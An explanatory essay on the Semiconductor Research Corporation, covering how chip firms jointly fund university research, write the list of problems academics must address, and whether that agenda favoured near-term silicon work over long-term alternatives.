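# Industry-set research needs and academic independence: from chip consortia to developer-funded AI safety research

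## Why did competing chip firms pay for university research together?

The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) is a non-profit research consortium in Durham, North Carolina, through which competing chip companies jointly fund university research. These companies, called member firms, pay annual dues into a common fund, which gives them a say in what the money supports. Professors and graduate students do the research, and every member firm may use the results.

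Unlike an ordinary grant-giver, SRC has its member firms write the list of problems, and an academic who wants the money has to propose work on something the firms have said they need. The arrangement is more than forty years old. It has become interesting outside the chip industry because AI developers (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train and sell advanced AI models) now pay for academic research on the safety of systems like their own, and who should choose the problems is an open question there too.

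### What rivals will share

Competing chip firms will jointly fund only research that is early or general enough that they are willing to share the results, which the industry calls precompetitive. Research on how silicon behaves as chip features shrink qualifies, because every chipmaker faces the same physics. Firms keep the layout of next year's processor to themselves, because a rival who saw it could copy it. A consortium's members decide among themselves what counts as precompetitive, since that depends on what they are willing to share rather than on the science.

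*Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (Sumney and Cavin, 2010), written by two of SRC's leaders, describes the university research that SRC sponsors as "precompetitive and targeted". Most of the problems described in later sections come from the targeting. Research can be general enough for forty companies to share and still address the topics those companies choose.

### What worried the firms

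*New Roles for Universities in Information Technology R&D* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1985) gives the fullest early account of SRC's origins. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which studied technology for the US Congress, traced SRC to worries about research, people and foreign competition.

The worry about research was that chip firms' own basic work, on which their later products would depend, was drifting towards near-term problems. Much of it was also redundant, since each firm ran much the same studies to keep up with the others. Research was growing more expensive and competition was reducing profits, so a long project looked like a poor investment for any one firm. Erich Bloch, an IBM vice-president who chaired SRC, told a House hearing in 1983 that some research had become too expensive for individual companies.

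If one firm pays a university for ten years of work on a new way to print circuits, it bears the whole cost, but its rivals also benefit. They can read the professor's published results for free and may hire the students who did the work. Each firm does better by letting another firm pay, and if they all reason that way, the work never gets done. A common fund solves part of the problem because the rivals who will benefit have also paid.

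There was a similar worry about people. Industry was hiring so many professors and advanced graduate students that universities were losing the staff who would train the next cohort. A firm that hired a good professor got all the benefit but bore only a small share of the damage. Robert Noyce, a founder of Intel, compared the situation to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by grazing one more animal on shared pasture until there is no grass left. OTA used the same image when it reported a fear that the industry had "overgrazed" its own supply of trained people.

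Japanese competition made these arguments urgent. In its profile of SRC, the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation describes the consortium as a response by Noyce and other executives to the large gains Japanese producers made in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The founders also took Japan as their model, because its firms and government already coordinated their research.

Nearly all of this diagnosis comes from people with a stake in SRC. OTA took it from an article by Noyce, Bloch's testimony and a conference paper that Sumney co-wrote, and did not measure how far corporate research had drifted or how much of it was duplicated. The founders may well have been right, since they were describing their own companies and the admission was not flattering. But they were also recruiting members and asking Congress for favourable treatment. Bloch testified that the federal tax credit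 for research had been an important factor in the decision to go ahead with SRC, and suggested that a larger credit for university research would bring in more industry money. The founders did say that the firms wanted longer-term research, but their statements are weaker evidence of what all the member firms wanted.

University electrical engineering departments had their own reasons to welcome a new sponsor. Federal research spending had stayed roughly flat in real terms for a decade, while laboratory equipment quickly became obsolete and cost more to replace. OTA cited a National Research Council estimate that university laboratories' backlog of needed instruments had grown from $200 million in 1970 to more than $1 billion in 1980.

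### The bargain, and its early scale

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, sponsored SRC's formation in 1981, and the new body incorporated in February 1982. It had four objectives:

- to increase semiconductor research in the United States;
- to share research efforts among the companies that paid for them;
- to strengthen research in universities;
- to attract more students to the field and improve their education.

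None of the four mentions a product or a deadline, and two are about the health of universities. SRC's founders had set it up to counter short-termism in their own laboratories, but critics would later accuse it of pulling academics towards short-term problems. Both can be true, because a project that takes four years to produce results looks distant to a manager with a chip to ship next spring but close to a physicist. OTA set out the founders' hopes and warned in the same chapter that working more closely with industry might shorten academic time horizons.

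SRC grew from 10 member firms to 40 by 1984. Its budget was $6 million in 1982, $10 million in 1983 and over $15 million in 1984, of which about $12 million was available for university projects. The first call for proposals drew 166 submissions from 63 universities, but only eight universities received contracts in the first year. By May 1984, SRC was supporting 125 faculty and research staff and 202 graduate students at 34 universities. It deliberately spread contracts around the country and beyond the established centres, but the large awards still went to strong departments. Cornell, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley together account for about 44% of the $13.6 million on the January 1985 funding list.

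These sums were small compared with what the firms spent on their own research and development. Bloch estimated that the semiconductor industry put 3 to 5 per cent of its research and development budget into basic research, or roughly $35 million to $50 million a year. On those figures, SRC's entire budget was about 1.5 per cent of the industry's research and development spending, but its $12 million for universities equalled between a quarter and a third of what the industry spent on basic research. The firms would barely notice a contribution that could matter a great deal to the academics who received it, and this imbalance is relevant to how much bargaining power each side had.

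SRC's members included chip makers such as Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, makers of chip-making equipment such as Varian and Perkin-Elmer, and also General Motors, Eastman Kodak and Xerox. SRC tied each firm's fee to its worldwide sales or purchases of chips, with a minimum of $60,000 a year. Every member got the same privileges, whatever it paid: reports and seminars on all the sponsored research, access to research databases, licence rights, and a wider pool of graduates to recruit from. The smallest members got about $200 of university research for each dollar of dues.

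SRC's member firms paid for research even though universities owned the patents and researchers published their results freely. They did so partly because they heard about results and met students before other firms did, and partly because they helped plan the research. Outsiders could read the papers once they were published but could not choose their topics. The right to set the agenda was therefore one of the main benefits of membership, and a reform that took it away would have left firms with much less reason to pay.

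### SRC and SEMATECH

People often confuse SRC with SEMATECH, a larger and better-known consortium. Fourteen US chipmakers and the federal government formed SEMATECH (short for Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology) in 1987 to improve how American factories made chips. It began work in Austin, Texas, the following year. The Department of Defense supplied about $500 million over five years, half of the consortium's early funding, so SEMATECH spent about as much in an average month as SRC had spent in all of 1984.

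SRC paid professors to study problems and train students, while SEMATECH worked on chip production, including the machines, materials and processes used in factories and the suppliers that American chipmakers depended on. In 1989, SEMATECH put substantial resources into GCA, a struggling Massachusetts maker of steppers, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The money helped modernise GCA's factory but did not bring in customers, and GCA's owner closed the company in 1993. The two consortia involved some of the same companies; GCA, for example, had also been a member of SRC. SEMATECH gave up federal matching funds after 1996, opened itself to foreign firms and ended in 2015.

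Twenty companies owned the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which from 1983 hired its own researchers on a budget of $50 million to $60 million a year. Of SRC, SEMATECH and MCC, only SRC worked mainly through universities, so it is the one to study to learn how firms' priorities affect academics. Applying findings about SEMATECH's factories or MCC's staff to professors would need further argument.

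### SRC today

SRC has outlived both. GrantForward, a database of research funders, credits it in an undated entry with more than 20 member companies, more than 100 partner universities and over 500 projects, on which more than 1,200 sponsored students work. The member firms are no longer only American. Mark LaPedus, who writes about the chip industry, lists Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, TSMC of Taiwan and the Japanese toolmaker TEL among them, although Americans founded SRC to catch up with Japan. Federal agencies, including the National Science Foundation, are now partners. *Semiconductor Research Corporation* (Logar, Anadon and Narayanamurti, 2014) describes SRC as funded by companies with some federal support, and its component programmes as working on different time scales. A judgement about one programme therefore may not apply to the others.

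SRC's present budget is harder to establish. According to the University of Florida's *Todd Younkin, Ph.D*, a short biography of SRC's chief executive, he oversees more than $100 million of research and development a year. But the biography also lists him as head of the SMART USA Institute, a federally backed centre for digital twins (detailed computer simulations of chips and the factories that make them). The Department of Commerce has since terminated the institute's federal award, as a December 2025 update to NIST's *Notice of Funding Opportunity* (2024) confirms, so the figure may now be lower. Lofgren and Stevens (2025), two Democratic members of the House science committee, called the decision arbitrary and asked for the reasons.

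SRC has kept to its founding idea since the setback. In 2026 it launched a programme called SPARC. The first 21 projects are worth more than $13 million and, according to LaPedus, address priorities that the member companies identified. A team from five universities will receive $4.05 million over three years for one group of five projects, according to Purdue University's *Purdue leads a team of five universities to receive $4.05 million* (2026).

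### Four terms

Arguments about SRC, and about industry money in general, tend to run several complaints together. Four terms help to keep them apart.

Research is relevant to the extent that it answers questions that people who could apply it need answered. In 2022 SRC gave an award to Ganesh Subbarayan, a Purdue engineer who models how stress builds up in solder that already contains flaws. A company whose chips fail when their solder cracks needs to know how that stress builds up. Supporters of SRC usually defend it on the grounds of relevance. For example, Purdue University's *Purdue-SRC partner in pursuit of advanced microelectronics, semiconductor workforce* praises the partnership for combining academic talent with industry's sense of which issues are most urgent.

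Independence is a researcher's freedom to choose the question and the method and to publish the result, even if it harms the funder. For example, if a toolmaker pays a professor to test its new machine, she is independent if she can publish a finding that a rival's machine works better. Researchers sometimes turn down money to keep that freedom. Staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told OTA that they declined some company projects because the commercial secrets involved were too valuable or because the work would have jeopardised scientific exchange.

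A time horizon is the expected time between starting a piece of research and using its result. SRC's early projects on circuit processes and computer-aided design aimed at commercially relevant results in three to five years. MCC's computer architecture programme had a ten-year horizon.

Agenda narrowing happens when a field studies a smaller range of questions, or shifts its effort toward the questions funders list. For example, ten laboratories might each study a different material for making transistors. A funder then offers grants for silicon, and five years later eight of the ten work on silicon. The field now knows less about the other materials than it would have otherwise, even though every professor chose freely and no one suppressed a paper. Surveys that ask academics whether they feel free will tend to miss agenda narrowing, because it can happen while every researcher reports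 complete independence.

Critics of SRC's arrangement say that the firms' lists favoured near-term problems and shifted graduate training towards what member firms wanted from recruits, and that academics who depended on the money lost some of their independence.

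## How do member firms decide what the universities study?

Member firms control SRC's research agenda by writing the list of problems and then choosing among the academics who offer to work on them. SRC's *Research Funding Opportunities*, a guide for applicants, makes members responsible for "articulating the research needs and selecting the research that best meets these needs".

The packaging call for projects starting in January 2025 is an example of this process. Packaging protects a finished chip, supplies it with power and connects it to other chips. At least five SRC programmes sought proposals in the spring of 2024, offering a total of $13.8 million, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Semiconductor Research Corporation announces 2024 call for research* (2024). That would pay for about 44 projects if each received the maximum allowed under the packaging call.

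### Where the needs come from

SRC draws its research needs from two planning documents that cover the whole chip industry. One is the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors, which SRC published in January 2021 and built around five "seismic shifts". Slides from a workshop a year later, hosted by IEEE (2022), the electrical engineers' professional body, describe these shifts as research priorities.

The Microelectronics and Advanced Packaging Technologies (MAPT) Roadmap followed in October 2023. It set out the research priorities and technical challenges that SRC thought the industry must tackle to achieve the plan's five shifts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, awarded SRC $300,000 to write the roadmap over 18 months. About 300 people from 112 companies, universities and government bodies contributed, according to SRC's *The MAPT Roadmap*. More than 370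 people from 132 organisations worked on the second edition, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Semiconductor Research Corporation Unveils MAPT Roadmap 2.0 to Accelerate U.S. Semiconductor Innovation* (2025).

Academics therefore have some say in the roadmaps. Two Purdue University professors were vice-chairs of chapters in the first edition, Carol Handwerker for workforce development and Ganesh Subbarayan, the solder specialist who won SRC's 2022 award, for packaging. In 2024 Subbarayan also gave two talks on digital twins, in a series on subjects that needed more attention in the next edition. The second edition introduced digital twins. The talks gave him a real chance to influence the list, though he may not have been the reason for the addition, since SRC won a $285 million federal award for its digital twins institute that November.

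Professors whom SRC already knows probably get most of these chances. Subbarayan, for example, co-led an SRC-funded packaging centre at Purdue. A newcomer is less likely to help write the chapter that later determines whether her own proposal is eligible.

A problem that appears in a roadmap may still never reach a call for research. SRC's *Packaging (PKG) Call for Research* covers only topics of "common pre-competitive interests among various member companies". A government scientist might get a problem into the roadmap, but if only one company cares about it, members have no reason to pay for it together.

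SRC has changed the form of the list. Illinois Tech (2019) told its researchers that white papers, SRC's short first-stage proposals, should address the needs in each programme's Research Needs document. SRC's *Packaging (PKG) Call for Research* (2022) still referred applicants to such a document. For the 2025 projects, SRC instead referred applicants to chapters and sections of the two industry-wide plans, although it still asked for codes from "the research needs document".

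A longer list could help academics, because a professor is more likely to find a heading that suits her work. It could also hurt them, because more proposals are eligible and more depends on the choice among them, which the members also make.

The range of programmes also changes. In 2019 SRC invited white papers on AI hardware and on logic and memory devices, but neither was among the five programmes that Silicon Semiconductor listed for 2024. Academics in a field without a programme have no SRC call to apply for that year. The gap may reflect SRC's budget rather than its members' loss of interest, because SRC issues calls as needs arise and as money allows.

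Some of the needs serve goals other than better products. In the same round, SRC's *Environment, Safety, and Health (ESH) Call for Research* invited work on making chip production safer and cleaner. SRC singled out PFAS, a class of long-lasting chemicals, and the powerful greenhouse gases that factories use to etch chips and clean equipment. Member firms have their own reasons to want substitutes, but people who live near the factories would benefit too.

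### The white paper

The packaging call was open to universities anywhere in the world, and a researcher could put her name to no more than two white papers. SRC set this timetable:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 April 2024 | SRC publishes the call |
| 7 May 2024 | Academics submit white papers |
| 9 July 2024 | SRC invites some of them to write full proposals |
| 6 August 2024 | Invited academics submit full proposals |
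| 1 October 2024 | SRC notifies the winners |
| 1 January 2025 | Projects start |

Applicants had four weeks to write the white paper, a week longer than in 2022. It could fill only one page, in type no smaller than ten points. On that page an applicant had to:

- name the need she was addressing, with its code;
- describe her approach and explain how it would be useful to member companies;
- say what she would achieve in three years;
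- show how the project would bring in more students, women, under-represented minorities or new researchers;
- give a yearly budget and the number of students it would support;
- mention any other money that would help the project;
- disclose any patents or software that might stop members from using the results.

This leaves little room for the science. It also means that an SRC applicant has to find a need on the list and fit her idea to it, while a professor applying to a funder with no list can start from whatever puzzles her and then argue that it matters. The SRC applicant may cite several codes if her project covers several needs, but SRC offered no code for projects that fit none of them. It also warned that it would exclude any submission that broke its guidelines, which asked for a code.

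### The full proposal and the review committee

If an academic's white paper succeeds, SRC invites her to submit a longer application. *Submissions using OpenWater*, SRC's guide to its online application system, allows five pages, excluding references, for an overview that must demonstrate technical merit, an innovative approach and relevance to industry. She also writes an entry for SRC's research catalogue and a finance plan that lists all her other current and pending funding and forecasts her monthly spending.

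According to SRC, a committee of member-company advisors and SRC technical staff judges both the white papers and the full proposals. SRC doesn't mention outside academics on this committee, though public science agencies usually ask them to review proposals. Company engineers are well placed to recognise a problem that holds up their work, but they are probably less good at recognising an important question that nobody in their industry has thought to ask.

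The criteria that SRC published for the packaging call are friendlier to academics than this procedure suggests. In descending order of importance, they were:

1. scientific and technical merit;
2. ingenuity, novelty and impact;
3. broadening participation, which includes support for new researchers and young faculty;
4. support for SRC's commitment to sustainability;
5. the investigators' capabilities, together with cost-effectiveness and realism.

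SRC used the same ranking in the 2022 packaging call and, for 2025 projects, in the *Hardware Security (HWS) Call for Research*. Usefulness to member companies is not among the five criteria. If reviewers follow the ranking, an original proposal on a minor need should rank above an unoriginal one on an urgent need. An applicant's track record counts for less than the idea, which should help early-career researchers.

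But applicants still have to show relevance before the ranking comes into play. They must match a listed need in the white paper, and SRC tells them elsewhere that reviewers assess full proposals for "relevance to the research agenda". In the packaging call, the number and size of contracts also depended partly on how well proposals supported the research needs. The ranking is therefore probably a way to choose among proposals that already address something the members want. Outsiders can't easily judge how faithfully reviewers apply it, because the calls give no scores or success rates.

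### What the contract asks for

The winner's university signs a Sponsored Research Agreement with SRC. The packaging call offered up to $105,000 a year, including university overhead, compared with $95,000 in 2022. SRC expected a project to last three years and receive up to $315,000 in total. But the first funding term is 12 months, and members intend to review each project annually before renewing it. A doctoral student usually needs more than a year to finish a thesis, so the professor takes on a student with no guarantee that the money will last.

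A project must also invoice for at least 90 per cent of its award by each annual renewal, or SRC subtracts the unspent money from later years. SRC does not allow extra time to finish work with leftover money.

In return for the award, SRC expects the researchers to:

- put students on the project from the start and encourage them to join SRC's research scholar programme;
- hold regular calls with industry liaisons, at least every four to eight weeks;
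- take part in an annual project review in person;
- fill out a scorecard of performance indicators every year;
- submit reports on the dates set in the proposal;
- help member firms to meet and hire the students;
- send SRC drafts of papers at least 60 days before the expected publication date;
- file patents in promising areas and disclose the inventions to SRC.

Industry liaisons, whom SRC called mentors in the 1980s, are engineers whom member firms assign to follow a university project. A professor is expected to speak to them between six and 13 times a year, often enough for them to influence the work while it is under way. This could benefit both sides, for example if a liaison warns a professor that factories abandoned a material two years ago and saves her students from wasting time on it. But a liaison can also nudge a project towards whatever his company needs that quarter.

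SRC advises applicants to promise at least one clear deliverable a year. Researchers can adjust the deliverables later if the programme manager and the liaisons agree, so a professor who finds something unexpected can pursue it, but only with the consent of people who represent the members.

The 60-day rule gives SRC time to look for patentable inventions before a paper makes them public. The packaging call mentions no right to block or edit a paper.

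### Patents, and work that SRC cannot fund

Universities own the patents that come out of SRC projects. In exchange for its money, SRC receives a worldwide, royalty-free, non-exclusive licence, which it passes on to its members so that they can make, use and sell the inventions. The university may also license its patents to companies outside SRC, unless SRC takes up its option to negotiate an exclusive licence.

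University ownership is a real concession, but it is worth less money than it seems. SRC's members include Intel, Samsung, TSMC and Micron, so many of the companies most likely to buy a licence to a chip-packaging patent already have one for free.

SRC will not fund research if existing patents or software, which it calls background intellectual property, would prevent its members from using the results. Suppose a professor offers to develop a faster way to find cracks in solder, but her method only works with software that belongs to a start-up. Even if she completed the project and published it, member firms would have to buy a licence from the start-up before they could use the results they had paid for. SRC must obtain a limited licence to the software or redesign the project to avoid it. Otherwise, it cannot sponsor the work.

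The rule makes sense for the members, because the right to use the results is a large part of what their dues buy. It affects some academics more than others. A professor whose earlier sponsor holds the patents on her best technique may have to leave that technique out. Inventions from other SRC projects do not count as background intellectual property, so a professor who has spent her career on SRC contracts is less likely to be affected. SRC warns that the start of a project can slip by several months if the applicant discloses an obstacle only after the contract has reached her university.

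### A proposal that fits no need

Suppose a professor wants to study how chip packages age over a hundred years, with a view to sensors that engineers could seal inside dams and bridges and never replace. Suppose also that no member firm sells such a product and no code on the list covers a similar topic.

The first item on the white paper is a code, and none fits her project. If she leaves it out, SRC may exclude her for breaking the guidelines before anyone considers the science. She could instead pick the nearest code, perhaps one for solder joints in cars, and rewrite her project to fit. This might get her through, but she would then be promising to study how packages survive 15 years in a car. SRC's catalogue would list a project on car electronics, and its readers wouldn't know she had wanted to study something else. This kind of agenda narrowing leaves almost no trace because the professor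 changes the project herself before she submits anything.

If she keeps the hundred-year question and the committee agrees to read it, she still has to explain how the work would be useful to member companies, and the advisors who judge her answer work for those companies. They may score the idea highly for merit and novelty, but they have a limited budget and many good proposals on problems that their colleagues have asked them to solve. If she passes this stage, she has to argue for the work's relevance again in the full proposal, to a committee drawn from the same groups.

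A patent could also stop the researcher. If a glass manufacturer paid for her earlier research and owns the sealing method she relies on, SRC needs the manufacturer to license the method or the researcher to use a different one.

Finally, she has to get through the annual reviews. Experiments on slow ageing may produce little in their first 12 months, and she might spend less than 90 per cent of her budget while she waits for samples to corrode. Her liaisons would be following work that their employers had no plans to use. The members would have several reasons to end the project, though none would oblige them to.

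The problems with the missing code, the blocking patent and the unspent budget come from written rules. The other obstacles depend more on people's judgement, and a sympathetic committee could let her past them. It would help if one advisor saw that a hundred-year study might reveal faults that also affect ordinary chips.

In the packaging call, SRC also introduced a pilot scheme of one-year gifts worth $25,000 for a small number of white papers. It intended them for "emerging principal investigators" and universities with innovative ideas that might grow into longer projects. SRC advised applicants to use the gifts to make their research more visible to industry sponsors.

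The seed gifts show that SRC saw a need to support ideas that were not ready for a full contract. But each gift was worth less than a quarter of one year's funding for an ordinary project, and SRC did not offer them in the environment and hardware security calls of the same round. Applicants also had to submit the same white paper, code included, as everyone else. SRC was even stricter about patents, refusing a gift to any submission with blocking background intellectual property. The gifts therefore made it easier for a newcomer to win some money for a listed need, but did much less for a professor whose question was not on the list.

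### What changed in 2026

SRC's newest call is for projects under its SPARC programme. Tel Aviv University's *2027 SPARC Solicitation for SRC Projects Program* (2026) gives the main terms. Academics still apply in two stages, with a concept paper due on 30 June 2026 and a full proposal on 14 September, and projects still last three years. The money and the topics are different:

| | Packaging call for 2025 | SPARC call for 2027 |
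|---|---|---|
| Topics | Packaging needs, each with a code | Analog and mixed-signal technology and design; advanced packaging; manufacturing and device technology |
| Funding per project | Up to $105,000 a year | $150,000 a year |
| Projects per proposal | One contract | One to three coordinated projects |
| Other funding | Encouraged | At least 20% cost-share required |

A team that wins three linked projects can receive $450,000 a year, more than four times the most that a packaging project could get in 2025. That is enough to support a group of students working on related problems. SPARC's first awards seem to have been even larger per project. The five projects that Purdue University leads average $270,000 a year each, though the figures may not be directly comparable.

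The cost-share rule is new for packaging researchers. Universities must contribute at least 20 per cent, which would come to $30,000 a year if SRC calculates it on its own $150,000. They may contribute in kind, for example with equipment or staff time. A rich engineering school can do this more easily than a small department, so the rule may hurt the newcomers SRC meant to help with its seed gifts.

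SPARC's topics are broad, and its description of a strong proposal leaves more room for open-ended work than the old calls did. According to Tel Aviv University, SRC wants exploratory, fundamental or applied research "well before industry's development phase". The professor with the hundred-year sensors could plausibly apply under advanced packaging. She would still face competition from work that member firms find more pressing, because the solicitation highlights fast-growing areas such as AI inference (running trained models).

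Some researchers may find fewer calls that fit their work than before. Hardware security and environmental safety each had its own call in 2024, but neither is among SPARC's three topics. A security specialist could try to fit her work under analog design or wait for SRC to issue another call.

Member firms still identify the priorities. The terms that Tel Aviv University gives do not include the review criteria, the patent licence or the rule on drafts, so the 2025 versions may not apply to SPARC projects.

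## Did the firms' list favour near-term problems?

SRC's main programme favoured problems close to the chips its members already made, and some of the best evidence comes from SRC's own people and records. It is much harder to show that universities did less long-term research as a result. At least part of SRC's money was new to them, and SRC later set up separate programmes for research that might take ten years or more to reach a product.

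### The warning in 1985

In *New Roles for Universities in Information Technology R&D*, OTA warned of shorter time horizons and of subtle changes in which topics academics chose. Fundamental breakthroughs often take decades, so even a funder that looked ten years ahead might overlook some problems. OTA asked how anyone would cover topics of no direct interest to industry, but did not answer the question.

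By that standard, SRC's aim of commercially relevant results in three to five years was short-term. This aim is different from the length of a contract. A three-year grant can pay for one step in a thirty-year inquiry, and the professor only has to show that she has taken that step. SRC wanted companies to be able to use the result within a few years, which rules out many first steps.

But OTA described this as a risk. SRC had been awarding contracts for only about two years, and OTA thought it too early to judge any of the new university-industry partnerships. It also found some longer-term planning at SRC, where company engineers and professors had met at workshops to agree on priorities for longer-term topics, including gallium arsenide, a semiconductor in which electrons move faster than in silicon.

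SRC's spokesmen cited its growing membership as an early sign of success. The growth showed that companies were satisfied, but they might also have been satisfied with a list of their own urgent problems.

### Staying with silicon

SRC's treatment of the silicon transistor, the tiny switch that produces a chip's ones and zeros, is a better test. For decades chipmakers improved their products mainly by shrinking transistors at the steady pace known as Moore's law. Engineers expected the shrinking to stop eventually but disagreed about when. Work on smaller silicon transistors was near-term research, while work on a different kind of switch was a long-term bet.

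*Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017), a doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, traces how SRC chose between shrinking the existing transistor and researching new kinds of device. It draws on SRC's archives, about 50 interviews and some 70 hours of observation at SRC meetings. During the 1980s, chip firms began to pay for joint research and cut back their own central laboratories. Research on new kinds of device survived mainly because of military funding. At the end of the 1990s, SRC's main programme still followed the industry's technology roadmap, which concentrated on shrinking the existing transistor. On this question, SRC had drifted towards the near term, as its founders had complained company research was doing.

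The industry acknowledged the problem in its 1994 roadmap, which said that the decline of corporate laboratories had left a major gap in American research. SRC and the chipmakers' trade body then commissioned a study, which found that neither industry nor government was spending enough on long-term work. In 1997 SRC responded with a programme of university centres, co-funded with the US defence research agency DARPA, but for most of the following decade these centres also kept to silicon.

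Cornell University, one of SRC's largest early recipients, had difficulty changing direction. For the first half of its 1999 reporting year, its SRC-funded researchers worked on very small silicon transistors. That spring SRC told them to look for a replacement. By September they had written a proposal to combine conventional silicon circuits with transistors that switch on the movement of single electrons. SRC's reviewers said it did not reach far enough, and SRC turned it down. The Cornell group's report to SRC described "uncertainty and turmoil" among faculty and students.

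Jeffrey Welser of IBM had the same problem when he became director of SRC's Nanoelectronics Research Initiative (NRI), which was looking for a successor to the silicon transistor. He told Khan that for the first couple of years the academics "would not think far enough out". Companies had spent years telling them that strange materials would never work and that the industry needed something for the next few generations of chips. When Welser asked for anything except a field-effect transistor, the standard design, professors did not believe that the firms meant it and kept bringing him field-effect transistors made of new materials.

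Welser was recalling events from several years earlier, and as a director explaining a slow start, he had some reason to blame the researchers he inherited. But his account also reflects badly on SRC and its members, and the Cornell report supports it. The professors had learned which ideas were not worth proposing, and they kept avoiding those ideas after the firms had changed their minds. A funder who wants bolder proposals may therefore have to wait years for them.

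The firms had good reason to stay with silicon, because its rivals had a poor record. Engineers promoted the tunnel diode, invented in 1957, as a possible replacement for the transistor, but no market for it appeared. In 1958 Westinghouse offered the US Air Force a radical scheme called molecular electronics, but by 1968 the programme had moved back towards ordinary integrated circuits. Khan also draws on Cyrus Mody's history of IBM's attempts to build computers from superconducting switches and from molecules. IBM researchers won support for these projects by combining exciting new science with warnings about silicon's limits, but silicon kept improving while the superconducting project ran into delays.

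Even good engineers misjudged when silicon would reach its limits. In 1983 Texas Instruments researchers calculated that shrinking transistors would stop being attractive below half a micrometre. By 2000 SRC was planning around a generation of silicon chips with features less than a twentieth of that size. A firm that had put its university research funding into silicon in 1983 would have chosen well.

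This is a good defence of the firms' commercial judgement, but a weaker answer to OTA, which was worried about problems that no company yet had a reason to care about.

### The search for a new switch

In 2003 three SRC scientists and an Intel colleague published an argument that changed SRC's plans. An ordinary transistor gives off heat when it switches because it moves electric charge, and the heat becomes harder to remove as engineers pack more transistors into the same space. The four authors calculated that heat would limit any switch that relied on moving electrons, whatever it was made of. Most of the alternatives then under study would therefore do little better than the best possible silicon. A real successor would probably have to represent ones and zeros with something other than charge, such as the direction of an electron's spin.

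In January 2004 Paolo Gargini of Intel proposed a research institute that would cost about $600 million a year, most of it public money. The trade body's board chose a much smaller scheme, the NRI, and placed it inside SRC. The NRI began in 2005 and made its first awards to university centres in 2006. Its task was to discover a new kind of device and pass it to industry by 2020. According to Khan, it was SRC's first programme to work entirely outside conventional silicon technology.

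In *Testimony before the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology* (2011), Welser said that the NRI's research was unlikely to reach a commercial product for ten years or more, at least twice the time horizon of SRC's early projects. He was asking Congress to protect federal nanotechnology funding, so stressing how distant the results were helped his case. But few of the proposed devices had even reached a working prototype, which fits his description.

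The firms spent very little on the search for a new switch. Five companies belonged to the NRI in 2011, and Khan puts their dues at around $1 million each a year. According to Welser's testimony, the industry spent $240 million on university research through SRC between 2005 and 2010, or about $40 million a year. On those figures, roughly an eighth of the university research money went to the search. The same companies and their American competitors spent about $25 billion on product-related research and development in 2010.

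Public money paid for most of the NRI. The trade body had hoped government would supply 90 per cent of the funding and industry 10 per cent. The National Institute of Standards and Technology contributed $2.75 million a year until 2012, and state governments helped pay for the centres. The National Science Foundation covered 90 per cent of the cost of another group of joint projects.

The firms still kept close control of the research, even though most of the money came from elsewhere and any product was at least a decade away. Workshops with academics and government officials had produced 13 research directions, and the NRI's planners adopted the first five. They also chose centre directors with long experience of working with industry. Two of the directors had each received more than 25 SRC contracts before 2006, but many of the researchers under them had never worked with SRC.

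From 2009 the NRI compared the proposed devices on common measures such as speed, energy use and size. Some academics worried that the firms would use the results to cancel projects. Afterwards they told Khan that they understood the industry's problems better, and they redesigned their devices to deal with the weaknesses. In 2011 the NRI asked each centre to concentrate on fewer ideas. The centre in Albany, New York, went from 21 lead researchers working on four kinds of device to 14 working on two.

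This narrowed the agenda of a long-term programme. The narrowing may have been sensible, since spreading a small budget over too many devices might have meant finishing none of them. But OTA had worried about topics as well as time horizons, and the NRI dealt mainly with time horizons.

### Why there was no successor by 2017

Khan found that neither the NRI nor anyone else had produced a successor to the silicon transistor by 2017. This does not prove that the NRI had failed, because its research was only 11 years old and Welser had warned that results would take at least a decade. Khan declined to judge it for a similar reason, but questioned whether the whole effort was large enough for the problem.

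Part of the difficulty was technical. In 2015 Intel researchers found that the connections between the new devices accounted for most of the delay and energy use. A better switch would not be enough without better wiring and new chip designs. But the NRI had set out to find a switch, and its members were mostly large manufacturers. Specialist chip designers, equipment suppliers and the companies that bought the chips did not take part. The firms' list may have been too narrow here because too few kinds of firm helped write it.

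Money was also short. American public spending on the field stayed roughly flat after the NRI began. DARPA turned towards quantum computing, and no other agency took clear responsibility. Earlier government programmes had helped American firms catch up with foreign rivals, but this time there was no rival to catch up with, because chipmakers everywhere faced the same physical limits. Some companies also had less reason to wait for a new switch, because chips designed for a single purpose, such as machine learning, offered large gains.

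Other researchers who studied the NRI were more hopeful. In the abstract of a National Science Foundation grant, listed in the research awards database Grantome, they suggested that such partnerships might help firms and governments respond to long-term technical challenges. Khan's less hopeful conclusion is compatible with this, because a partnership can be a reasonable way to organise the work and still be too small to finish it.

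The NRI is partly evidence that SRC's main programme was short-sighted and partly evidence that the consortium could correct itself. If the ordinary list had made room for radical ideas, SRC would have had less need for a separate programme with its own members and budget. The NRI also came 11 years after the warnings in the 1994 roadmap. But the firms acted while silicon was still improving, and they pushed the professors to look further ahead than the professors wanted to.

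The correction came late, once the firms saw that a distant problem threatened their own business, and the public paid for most of it. There is no reason to expect a similar correction for a long-term problem that threatens no member firm, such as making a sensor last a hundred years inside a dam.

### Would universities have done more without SRC?

SRC's defenders can accept most of this criticism and still argue that, without SRC, universities would have done less silicon research of any kind. Suppose a department has $1 million of federal money for long-term physics and then wins another $1 million from SRC for near-term work on silicon. The department's average project now has a shorter time horizon, but nobody has given up any long-term research.

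Evidence from the early years gives this argument decent support. OTA had no doubt that SRC had created additional research opportunities at a range of universities. Khan's history helps explain why silicon research needed a sponsor. Military agencies spent much of their money on more exotic devices, and no single chip firm had much reason to pay for shared research on ordinary ones.

In their 2014 study of SRC, Logar, Anadon and Narayanamurti also credited it with using industry money to develop a robust field of university research over more than 30 years. They thought federal research programmes might copy some of its practices, including frequent contact between funders and researchers. A charitable trust, not SRC, paid for the study.

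But their evidence came mainly from people with a stake in SRC. Of the 19 people they interviewed, nine worked for SRC or ran its programmes, eight came from industry and two were professors. They were well placed to judge whether SRC runs efficiently and pleases its members, which is what much of the praise concerns. However, the firms wrote the list, so their satisfaction with it is weak evidence of whether it was too short-term. Two professors are too few to show what academics had stopped working on.

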